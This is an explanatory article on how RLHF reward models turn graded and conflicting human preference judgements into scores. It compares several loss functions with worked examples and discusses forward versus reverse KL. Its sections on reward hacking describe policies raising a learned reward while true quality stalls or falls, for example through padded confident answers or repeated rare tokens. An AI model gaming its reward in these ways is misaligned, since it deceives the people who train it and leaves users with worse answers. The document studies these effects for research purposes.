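# How reward models fit graded human preferences, and how the fit affects reward hacking

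## From graded judgements to a reward that a policy can exploit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's opinions of their answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula, such as tact or clarity. Lambert's (2026) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of answers and use them to train a second network, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, they adjust the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers receive higher numbers.

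Human annotators often give graded judgements ("slightly better", "4 out of 5"), and they often disagree. Developers must therefore decide whether the reward model should learn the average judgement, the most common one, or the full distribution when annotators are divided or express only a weak preference. This choice may affect how easily the policy can raise its score without improving its answers.

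Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the language model writes two answers. Answer A gives the method in three sentences. Answer B gives the same method, explains the chemistry and adds a warning about hot water. An annotator marks A as slightly better, and the reward model trains on her judgement along with thousands of others. When the policy later writes an answer about a coffee stain, the reward model scores it without any further input from annotators, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. If annotators leaned slightly towards short answers across many prompts, the policy will become terse. Whether it becomes a little terse or far too terse depends partly on how the trainer turned "slightly better" into a number.

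### How annotators record a judgement

The simplest format is a binary choice between two answers. Many developers also ask how strong the preference is. Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Anthropic used an eight-point scale in its early work, then converted the ratings to binary labels for training. Annotators can also rate each answer separately, usually from 1 to 5, where 3 means something like "acceptable, but nothing special".

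Comparing two answers directly can reveal a preference that separate ratings miss. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same answers. Annotators first rated each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness and several other qualities. They then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), or declared that neither was valid. The researchers left zero off the scale to discourage neutral verdicts and make annotators look harder at small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases.

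Other designs keep the zero. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses a scale on which zero can mean either that the annotator finds two answers about equal or that she is unsure which is better. The trainer learns something about the answers in the first case, but mostly about the annotator in the second.

Ambiguity can arise within one annotator or between several. A single annotator may be so close to indifferent that she would have given the opposite answer at another time, or several annotators may each be sure of their view and contradict one another. Disagreement between annotators is easy to measure when several people judge the same pair. Researchers often report it as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The kappa for the raw verdicts in HelpSteer2-Preference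 is 0.489. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and 0.389 for the separate helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2.

Published datasets show more agreement than this because their makers clean them. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three verdicts that lay closest together, discarded the 10% of tasks in which those three differed by more than two points, and rounded the mean of the rest to a whole number. That raised kappa to 0.843. A pair with the verdicts −1, −1 and +1 has a mean of −1/3, which rounds to zero, and 22% of the samples ended up at zero in this way. The researchers left those out of training too, reasoning that a near-zero average signals low confidence and may add noise, and kappa rose to 0.878. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied much the same method to more than 40,000 comparisons,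 and released the zero pairs but did not train on them.

The filter leaves only pairs with a winner, so the reward model never trains on two answers that deserve the same score. Nothing in its data directly discourages oversensitivity, which means giving different scores to equally good answers, and the agreement figures do not measure this problem.

The grade "better" also doesn't stand for a fixed difference in quality. In the HelpSteer3 data, the general, science and coding verdicts came from annotators at Scale AI and cluster near −2 and +2. The multilingual verdicts came from annotators at a different vendor and cluster near zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgements, but they add that the multilingual prompts may have been easier and the answers closer in quality.

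### From verdicts to scores

The usual reward model is a language model with one extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of an answer into a number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with verdicts, most trainers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which also serves to rank sports teams. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer is the logistic function of the score gap:

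$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}.$$

Only the gap between the two answers' scores affects the predicted preference, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. A gap of zero means an even split. If 70% of annotators prefer the first answer, the gap that matches is $\ln(0.7/0.3)=\ln(7/3)$, about 0.85. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of about 2.2, and 99% to about 4.6.

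Training adjusts the network to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. For a pair in which the annotator chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, the log-loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Now let ten annotators judge the two stain-removal answers, and let seven choose A. If the trainer keeps all ten verdicts, the average loss at a gap of $\Delta$ is $-0.7\log\sigma(\Delta)-0.3\log\sigma(-\Delta)$. Its slope is $\sigma(\Delta)-0.7$, so the loss bottoms out where the predicted probability is exactly 0.7 and the gap is 0.85. If the trainer keeps only the majority verdict, the loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. That is 0.36 at a gap of 0.85 and 0.05 at a gap of 3, and it goes on falling for as long as the gap grows. Training ends at some finite number only because the developer stops it or because other examples pull the scores back. (Losses made for graded verdicts behave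 differently again.)

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions about annotators that is sufficient for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. Every answer has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each answer and always picks the answer with the higher total. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution across annotators. The formula then gives the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers one answer to the other. Sun and colleagues point out that the same formula also follows if the randomness is in the act of judging. A 70% probability can therefore mean that seven out of ten annotators firmly prefer A, or that a single annotator would choose A seven times out of ten. The score gap is 0.85 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

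Sun and colleagues note that in typical reward-model data each answer appears in only one comparison, so no pair shows a 70% preference. The averaging happens across pairs, because the network gives similar answers similar scores. If the brief answer wins seven out of ten similar comparisons, the best fit is a score gap of about 0.85 in favour of brevity in all ten. How much the policy gains by shortening an answer about wine therefore depends on how other people judged answers to other prompts.

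### Training the policy against the score

If developers maximised the score alone, the policy could wander into text unlike anything the annotators had judged. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and strings of special characters as symptoms of a run that has gone off the rails. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the model with which the training started. KL divergence is the average, over answers that the policy writes, of the logarithm of a ratio: the probability that the policy gives the answer, divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $\beta$ for the strength of the charge, training looks for the policy that achieves

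$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Training maximizes the policy's average score minus beta times its distance from the starting policy. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) sets a maximum distance instead of subtracting a penalty.

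The best policy for this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. A score gap of $\Delta$ between two answers therefore multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For the gap of 0.85 and a beta of 1, the factor is 7/3, and a policy that started at even odds would write the favoured answer 70% of the time. With beta at 0.1, the factor is about 4,800, and the policy would almost never write the other answer, even though only a mild majority of annotators preferred the favoured one.

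Under a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between a reward model's scores matters. Doubling every gap has the same effect as halving beta, and if the reward model stretches some gaps more than others, no single change of beta can correct for this. This qualifies Sun and colleagues' argument that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order, since any transformation of the scores that keeps the order still identifies the best answer. Their argument is correct when a developer simply picks the top-scoring answer from a batch.

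### Reward hacking and how researchers measure it

Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises the learned reward while the quality that the reward stands for stagnates or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly defines the related term overoptimization as the score continuing to improve while quality stalls and then worsens. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than shorter ones, and repeated rare tokens that raise the score through a quirk of the reward model. Reward hacking differs from ordinary overfitting because the policy gets better at earning the score on new prompts as well as old ones.

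Detecting reward hacking requires a measure of true quality separate from the reward model, but collecting fresh human judgements throughout a training run is expensive. A cheaper substitute is to split the human data in half and train a reward model on each half. The policy then trains against one model, and the other is used to check its progress. When Anthropic tried this in 2022, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second after roughly 150,000 training samples.

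In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built the design that most later work follows. They replaced the human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true quality of an answer. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90% of these labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Because the gold model costs little to run, they could measure true quality at any point.

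They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Either way the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on climbing. Gao and colleagues measured the distance from the starting policy as $d$, the square root of the KL divergence, and found that two short formulas fit the gold score:

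$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. Roughly, $a$ describes how fast true quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly hacking reduces the gain. In the best-of-$n$ case, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still held when they tested it at $n=60{,}000$.

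Larger proxies and more data led to higher gold scores and less hacking, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely did better than chance. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending the run sooner would, but did not raise the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

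Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy would score length highly everywhere, including at lengths where more words no longer help. Random error in the proxy does not alone explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would partly select answers whose noise happened to be high. The gold score would then rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise.

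The pattern still appears in recent work. In a medical training run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written grading criteria instead of a learned reward model, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then declined while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. But an inaccurate proxy does not always lead to hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting the answers it scores highest cannot do systematic harm. An error in the reward model leads to hacking only if it ranks some answers above better ones and the optimisation can reach the overrated answers.

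### Averaging and mode-seeking

The best solution to an averaging fit is the mean of the judgements, while a mode-seeking fit reproduces the most common judgement and ignores the rest. Suppose five annotators rate two more answers to the wine question. One answer opens with a joke and gets 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1. The other is plain and gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The averages are 3.4 and 3.8, so an averaging fit scores the plain answer higher. The most common ratings are 5 and 4, so a mode-seeking fit scores the joke higher. A policy that trains against the first reward model will drop the jokes, and one that trains against the second will tell more of them, even though two of the five annotators rated the joke 1. A distributional reward model, which predicts a spread of possible scores, would preserve both the average and the most common rating, so the choice between them could be made later.

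The two fits can agree on the order of two answers but disagree on the size of the gap. With the seven-to-three vote on stain removal, averaging gives brevity an advantage of 0.85. A mode-seeking fit may push that advantage up towards the one it gives to a quality on which all ten annotators agree, such as not ruining the shirt. Policy training reinforces whatever raises the score most easily, and trimming a few sentences is easier than knowing more about fabric. Mode-seeking should therefore make hacking easier, but this reasoning is incomplete. An averaging fit also gives brevity an advantage that the policy can exploit, and if the three dissenting votes were careless mistakes, it understates a real difference in quality.

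Gao and colleagues' experiment cannot settle this question because its labels contain no disagreement. The answer that the gold model scored higher always won, however small the margin, which amounts to a mode-seeking treatment of every close comparison. They also tried drawing labels at random, found the results noisier, and returned to fixed labels.

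## What each loss function learns from a split verdict

In the wine stain example, answer A is short and leaves out the warning about hot water, while answer B is longer and includes it. Of ten annotators who compare them, six mark A as slightly better because it is easier to follow, and four mark B as significantly better because hot water can set the stain and ruin the shirt. A reward model can represent this split only through the score gap $\Delta=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$, and the loss function determines its value. Five published losses give five different results, and two of them put B ahead.

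### Ten verdicts, five gaps

Most trainers reduce graded verdicts to a winner and a loser, as Lambert notes, and no method of using the strength of a preference has become standard. With the ordinary log-loss, keeping only the majority's choice puts no finite limit on the gap, as with the seven-to-three vote. Keeping all ten votes but dropping the grades gives a predicted probability of 0.6 and a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, about +0.41. Without the grades, the votes of the four annotators who worried about the shirt have the same weight as everyone else's.

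The remaining losses use the grades. Here $z$ is the grade an annotator gave, and $d=r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)$ is the difference in reward between the answer she chose and the one she rejected.

Soft labels turn each grade into a probability. *Beyond Binary Preferences* credits this approach to Gunter and colleagues at Apple and gives the loss as

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-p(z)\log\sigma(d)-\big(1-p(z)\big)\log\sigma(-d).$$

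Typical targets are 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". The six verdicts for A then have a target of 0.75 each, and the four for B have a target of 0.95 each in B's favour, or 0.05 in A's. The average target for A is $0.6\times0.75+0.4\times0.05=0.47$, so the gap is $\ln(0.47/0.53)$, about −0.12.

Wang and colleagues introduced a strength-scaled loss in HelpSteer2-Preference. It multiplies the ordinary log-loss by a weight of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for the top grade:

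$$L_{\text{scaled}}=-m(z)\log\sigma(d).$$

They compare the effect to showing the network the strongly graded pairs more often. The six mild verdicts now weigh 6 in total and the four strong ones 12, so the predicted probability for A is 6/18. The gap is $\ln(1/2)$, about −0.69.

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) put the grade inside the logistic function, as a margin that the chosen answer has to clear:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=-\log\sigma\big(d-m(z)\big).$$

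One version of the margin loss sets the margins at 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better". If 60% of raters prefer one response with a margin of 1 and 40% prefer the other with a margin of 3, the fitted reward gap $\Delta$ between the first response and the second satisfies $0.6\,\sigma(1-\Delta)=0.4\,\sigma(3+\Delta)$. The solution is a gap of about +0.40, where both sides equal about 0.387.

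| Loss | Fitted gap in A's favour | Share preferring A that the gap implies |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | no finite limit | approaches 100% |
| All votes, grades dropped | +0.41 | 60% |
| Margins of 3/2/1/0 | +0.40 | 60% |
| Soft labels of 0.95/0.85/0.75/0.65 | −0.12 | 47% |
| Strength scaling of 3/2/1 | −0.69 | 33% |

Policy training magnifies the differences. With a beta of 0.1 and a starting policy equally likely to write A or B, the best policy under the plain average of votes would write A about 58 times as often as B, while the best policy under strength scaling would write B about a thousand times as often as A.

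The sign changes because the losses differ in how much more pull they give a strong verdict than a mild one. A verdict's pull on the gap is the slope of its loss. At a gap of zero, every ungraded vote has a pull of 0.5, so the six votes for A outweigh the four for B. Strength scaling multiplies the pull by the weight, so the four strong verdicts pull as hard as twelve mild ones. With soft labels the pull is $p(z)-0.5$, which is 0.25 for each mild verdict and 0.45 for each strong one, so the totals are 1.5 for A and 1.8 for B. With margins the pull is $\sigma(m)$, or 0.73 and 0.95, and the totals are 4.4 for A and 3.8 for B. Since $\sigma$ never exceeds 1, the four strong verdicts could not outweigh these six mild ones however large Meta made the top margin.

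The winner therefore depends on numbers that the developer picked. With strength scaling, B wins if the top grade weighs more than 1.5 times as much as "slightly better". With soft labels, B wins only if the top grade has a probability above 0.875, so a developer who had chosen 0.85 would have trained a reward model that prefers A. *Beyond Binary Preferences* objects that none of the three methods includes a model of how annotators choose grades, so the developer has no way to tell which values are right.

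### Margins exaggerate contested gaps

The near-match between +0.40 and +0.41 is a coincidence. Suppose instead that all ten annotators choose the top grade but still split six to four. The weights in the scaled loss cancel, and the gap is +0.41 again. Soft labels give a target of 0.59 and a gap of +0.36. The margin loss gives a gap of about +2.3, as though 91% of people preferred A.

This happens because neither side's margin of 3 is close to being met when the gap is near zero, so every verdict pushes on the gap with almost full force. The four verdicts for B keep doing so as the gap grows in A's favor. The six for A balance them only once each has fallen to about two thirds of full force, which doesn't happen until the gap is close to 3. A margin loss therefore favors the majority most strongly when annotators disagree most firmly.

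The measurements in *Llama 2* fit this arithmetic. The margin raised the reward model's accuracy on pairs that annotators found easy to separate, and a larger margin raised it further. The margin also pushed scores into two clusters towards the extremes, and the larger margin strengthened this clustering. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, as Lambert reports, the improvement shrank with scale.

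The losses also differ on unanimous verdicts. If all ten annotators call A slightly better, soft labels stop the gap at $\ln 3$, about 1.1. If all ten call it significantly better, the gap stops at 2.9. Under the other four losses, the gap has no limit at either grade. A weight of 3 makes the network learn from a pair faster but doesn't cap the gap. With a margin of 3, the loss keeps falling after the gap passes 3. Soft labels are the only one of the five losses in which "slightly better" corresponds to a particular size of gap. Their drawback is that when all ten annotators call A slightly better, the fitted reward model predicts that only 75% would prefer A.

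### One verdict per pair

Few datasets pass ten verdicts on a pair to the loss. Suppose five annotators judge the stain answers under the rules of HelpSteer2-Preference, and three call A slightly better while two call B much better. The filter keeps only the three identical verdicts for A. The pair enters training as "A slightly better" with a weight of 1, and its label no longer reflects the hot water. The scaled loss can still give stronger verdicts more influence across similar pairs, but the filter has already removed the minority verdicts from this one.

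Such disagreement is also common outside research datasets. Apple's *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a preference loss similar to the company's 2024 version, with separate ratings of single answers as a regulariser. In random samples of Apple's preference data, annotators disagreed on about 20–30% of the comparisons, mostly for prompts that were subjective, difficult or obscure. They also had trouble judging how helpful the answers in these comparisons were.

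Wang and colleagues compared losses on the same data, using a language model with 70 billion parameters as the base. They tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher. The scaled loss reached 92.7%, while the margin loss and the plain log-loss both reached 91.5%. On the hardest chat comparisons, the scaled loss reached 83.5%, the margin loss 78.5% and the plain log-loss 80.3%. The researchers also trained a regression model to predict the helpfulness ratings, coded from 0 to 4, by minimising squared error. This is the simplest averaging fit, and it scored 93.0%. Training that regression model further with the scaled loss raised the score to 93.7%, probably because ratings and comparisons hold complementary information.

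These differences are small, and RewardBench accuracy depends only on which of two responses scores higher, whereas a policy trained with a KL penalty is also affected by the size of the gap. Wang and colleagues trained a policy against their strongest reward model, and the policy scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but one policy from one reward model isn't enough to show which loss leaves less room for hacking.

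### Learning what the grades mean

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces the hand-picked numbers with ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Picture the score gap as a point on a line. Six thresholds $\zeta_{-3}<\zeta_{-2}<\zeta_{-1}<\zeta_1<\zeta_2<\zeta_3$ cut the line into seven segments, one for each grade from −3 to +3, with "about equal" in the middle. The annotator perceives the gap with some random error and reports the segment in which her impression falls. If $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ bound the segment of grade $z$, then

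$$P(z)=\sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}}-\Delta)-\sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}}-\Delta),$$

and the likelihood form of the loss is $-\log P(z)$. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the reward model. The symmetric version makes the thresholds for preferring A mirror those for preferring B, and the asymmetric version lets them differ.

The all-threshold form drops the probability model and adds up a separate log-loss for each threshold:

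$$L_{\text{AT}}=\sum_{l}-\log\sigma\big(\nu_l\,(\zeta_l-\Delta)\big).$$

Here $\nu_l$ is −1 if the verdict lies above threshold $l$ and +1 if it lies below. (The rule printed in the paper puts +1 in the same segment as 0, which contradicts its own likelihood formula. If the code has the same slip, the results for this form are too pessimistic.)

With the ten verdicts on the wine stain, the likelihood form can favour either answer, depending on the thresholds it has learned from the rest of the data. Thresholds of ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3 give a best gap of about −0.5, in favour of B, while thresholds of ±2, ±3 and ±4 give one of about +0.8, in favour of A. In the second case the annotators use "about equal" for a wide range of small differences, so even "slightly better" is evidence of a sizeable gap. As with margins, no single verdict can contribute a gradient larger than 1, which limits the influence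 of the strong minority.

The all-threshold form picks B for any symmetric thresholds. At its optimum, the expected number of thresholds below a verdict matches the observed average. The six "A slightly better" verdicts each lie above four thresholds and the four "B significantly better" verdicts lie above none, so the average is 2.4. A gap of zero corresponds to three, so the fitted gap must be negative. This is equivalent to following the sign of the mean grade, $(6\times1-4\times3)/10=-0.6$. The all-threshold form is therefore strictly an averaging fit, while the likelihood form lies somewhere between the mean and the majority.

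Both forms need regularisation. Suppose every score gap in the training data already lies in the correct segment for its verdict. Doubling all the scores and thresholds keeps each gap in its segment but moves it further from the boundaries, so the loss falls. The loss keeps falling as the multiplier grows, so there is no finite solution, for much the same reason as with majority labels. A pair with conflicting verdicts would prevent this, since its gap cannot lie in two segments, but the datasets supply only one verdict per pair, and a large network can fit nearly all of them. The paper therefore adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Thresholds and scores grew throughout training without the penalty, but settled with $\lambda$ at 0.1 or 1.

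### How the ordinal losses performed

Afsharrad and colleagues used three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and two datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. On each of the six combinations, they trained reward models with margins, strength scaling, soft labels and three ordinal variants. The symmetric likelihood form averaged 78.5% on RewardBench, against 76.8% for strength scaling, 75.4% for margins and 73.8% for soft labels. It scored highest in three combinations on RewardBench and in four on RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests subtle errors and sensitivity to style. Every run used the same random seed, so a lead of a point or two in any single combination means little. Despite their low average, soft labels scored highest in one combination on RewardBench, with 80.7% against 76.8% for the symmetric likelihood form.

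Learning the thresholds also lets the reward model predict the grade itself. On the HelpSteer3 validation data, the symmetric form picked the exact grade about 55% of the time and came within one grade about 85% of the time. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the figures were 29.7% and 72.5%. The researchers then froze reward models trained with the other losses and fitted thresholds to them. None came within one grade on more than 48.7% of the test pairs. The frozen strength-scaled model picked the exact grade on 27.2% of the training pairs but only 10.9% of the test pairs, which is worse than guessing at random among seven grades. Training had probably stretched the gaps on familiar pairs, so thresholds that suited those gaps were in the wrong places for new ones.

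When the plain Bradley-Terry reward model ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, it scored the worse answer higher by 3.8 on average and by as much as 20. For the symmetric ordinal model, the average was 0.5 and the maximum about 2.5. Afsharrad and colleagues say this 87% reduction in the average matters for reinforcement learning because a confident error can badly mislead a policy. Part of the reduction is only rescaling, because the penalty on thresholds shrinks all the scores, including the gaps on correctly ranked pairs. A developer could undo the shrinkage by lowering beta. In both models the largest error is about five times the average error, so the shape of the distribution may hardly have changed. Rescaling cannot explain why the number of errors fell from 433 to 282.

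The ordinal model also tolerated imprecise grades. Its RewardBench accuracy was 84.6% when every training label was randomly shifted up or down by one grade, compared with 84.3% with clean labels. Accuracy fell to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were replaced with random ones, and to 75.7% when half were. None of the experiments trained a policy.

### Does the stated grade measure strength?

All the graded losses assume that "significantly better" indicates a larger gap than "slightly better". Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested this against other signs of strength. Their method never converts a grade into a number. It sorts a group of comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest and trains the reward model so that its score gaps come out in the same order. For two comparisons with gaps $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the first preference is the stronger,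 the model maximises

$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\times\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always ranks last and keeps the other gaps positive. The factor on the right is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, and the whole expression reduces to it when a group has only one comparison. Only the order matters, so an annotator who calls everything "significantly better" does no harm as long as the trainer ranks her verdicts only against each other.

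Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and repeated each run with 30 random seeds. Ranking comparisons by how far the annotators agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over the plain log-loss. Ranking them by the annotators' stated strength of preference raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking by response time, on the theory that people decide faster when they feel strongly, did not help. The researchers suggest that stated strength is noisy, and that MultiPref's only two strength labels, "slightly" and "clearly", leave few comparisons to rank. Even so, agreement among annotators was a better guide to the size of a gap than the strength they stated. For the wine stain, this would mean placing a six-to-four pair near the bottom of the ranking and keeping its gap small, whatever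 the four said about the shirt.

Kaufmann and colleagues also trained policies on three simulated robots and a motorway merging task, using preferences generated from the true reward. Policies generally did better with the ranking method than with the plain log-loss, but the differences often fell within the margin of error. They leave the question of language models to future work.

### Three meanings of "mode-seeking"

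"Mode-seeking" can describe a trainer who keeps only the majority label, a way of fitting one probability distribution to another, or the behaviour of a policy. People who confuse these meanings make wrong predictions about reward models.

The second meaning comes from the two directions of the KL divergence. Let $p$ be the share of annotators who prefer A and $q=\sigma(\Delta)$ the share that the reward model predicts. Then

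$$D_{\text{forward}}=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},\qquad D_{\text{reverse}}=q\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

Log-loss is forward KL plus a constant. Forward KL penalizes a fit that gives low probability to something common in the target, so the fit tends to spread across the whole target. Reverse KL penalizes probability placed where the target has little, so the fit can concentrate on one peak and miss the others, which is why many authors call it mode-seeking.

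With two outcomes, the prediction $q$ can equal $p$ exactly, which makes both divergences zero, so reverse KL doesn't pick a mode. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this two-outcome form to train image generators. The preferred image gets a target of $1-\alpha$, and the best gap is $\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$, the log-odds of the soft label. With $\alpha = 0.4$, this gap is +0.41, the same as log-loss gives for six votes against four.

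Log-loss and reverse KL give different predictions when a single reward gap has to fit several targets. Suppose the network can't distinguish two pairs, one with a target of 0.95 and the other with a target of 0.5. Log-loss averages the probabilities and predicts 0.725. Reverse KL averages the log-odds, 2.94 and 0, to get 1.47, which is a probability of about 0.81. This is closer to the firmer target, but the even split still lowers the prediction from 0.95.

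Reverse KL's lean toward the majority answer can become extreme if the trainer fits each vote separately with a nearly certain label. For the six-to-four split, a target of 0.99 for whichever answer each annotator chose leads a model trained with reverse KL to predict 71% for A. A target of 0.9999 raises the prediction to 86%, and it approaches 100% as the targets approach certainty. With log-loss, the prediction stays at 60% throughout. A trainer who uses reverse KL should therefore pool the votes on each pair before fitting, or the predictions will end up close to those from training on the majority label.

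The policy meaning concerns a later stage, when the reward model's scores already exist. The KL penalty in the usual RLHF objective is a reverse KL, and maximising that objective is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL from the policy to the optimal policy, which is the starting model reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the policy can't match that target exactly, it may concentrate on one kind of high-scoring answer and neglect others. This mode-seeking can occur in the same way whether the reward model averaged its annotators or followed the majority.

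Minimising reverse KL can fail to settle on one peak, even though it is called mode-seeking. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to fit a single bell curve to a target made of two. The fitted curve spread across both peaks and put probability in the valley between them. It settled on one peak when they reduced the weight of the entropy term, which rewards variety. In a language model, reducing the weight to 0.9 lowered the entropy of the answers from 1.32 to 1.11 and raised the score on a set of school maths problems from 26.4% to 28.8%, a gain close to the run-to-run variation. They trained the policy directly on preference pairs, so there was no separate reward model for it to exploit.

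### Ratings with two peaks

A fit to human judgements can properly be mode-seeking only if the judgements can take more than two values and the fitted distribution has a single peak. Ratings meet the first condition. Suppose 55% of annotators give answer A a 4 because it reads well, and 45% give it a 1 because it omits a warning about hot water. Everyone gives answer B a 3. An averaging fit scores A at $0.55\times4+0.45\times1=2.65$ and ranks B first, while a mode-seeking fit scores A at 4, its most common rating, and ranks A first.

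The direction of the KL divergence now matters. If we blur each group of ratings for A into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 and fit one bell curve to the pair, forward KL centres the fit on 2.65, where there are hardly any ratings, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. Reverse KL centres it almost exactly on 4 and keeps it narrow, so neither the score nor the apparent certainty reflects the 45%. If the two groups were closer together, reverse KL might cover both, as it did for Omura and colleagues.

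A policy trained on the modes can ignore everyone who gave a 1, as with the answer that opened with a joke. Training on the means prevents this but creates a different incentive, because the policy gains as much by raising one rating from 1 to 4 as by raising three ratings from 3 to 4.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), which appeared in February, describes a distributional reward model that leaves both options open. It asks a language model to score an answer from 1 to 9 and reads off the probability of each numeral. Training uses ordinary comparisons. If $p_c(s)$ and $p_r(s)$ are the probabilities of score $s$ for the chosen and rejected answers, the chance that the chosen answer wins is

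$$P(y_c\succ y_r)=\sum_{s=1}^{9}p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t).$$

Training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the chosen answer's distribution is higher than one drawn from the rejected answer's, with a tie counting as a failure. This moves the chosen answer's distribution towards 9 and the rejected answer's towards 1.

The paper argues that such a model can represent disagreement, because a distribution can have two peaks. It can, but comparisons alone don't determine the distribution's shape. If the model gives B a score of 5 with certainty, it fits the six-to-four vote perfectly when A gets a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4, for a mean of 7. It fits equally well when A gets a 6 with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4, for a mean of 4. The mean ranks A above B in the first case and below B in the second. Something other than the votes has to determine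 which distribution the model learns, such as the language model's existing tendencies with numerals. A variant of the method supplies some of the missing information by labelling answers as good, normal or bad and steering their scores towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3.

The largest gains came from how the researchers converted the distribution into a score. Taking the most probable score (the mode) instead of the mean lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to ties. With only nine possible scores, two decent answers may both peak at 7 while their means differ in the second decimal place. The result shows that the mode loses fine distinctions, but it is little evidence for averaging on answers like A, whose mean and mode point in opposite directions. Replacing the training loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter model lowered performance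 by only 1.1% to 2.1%.

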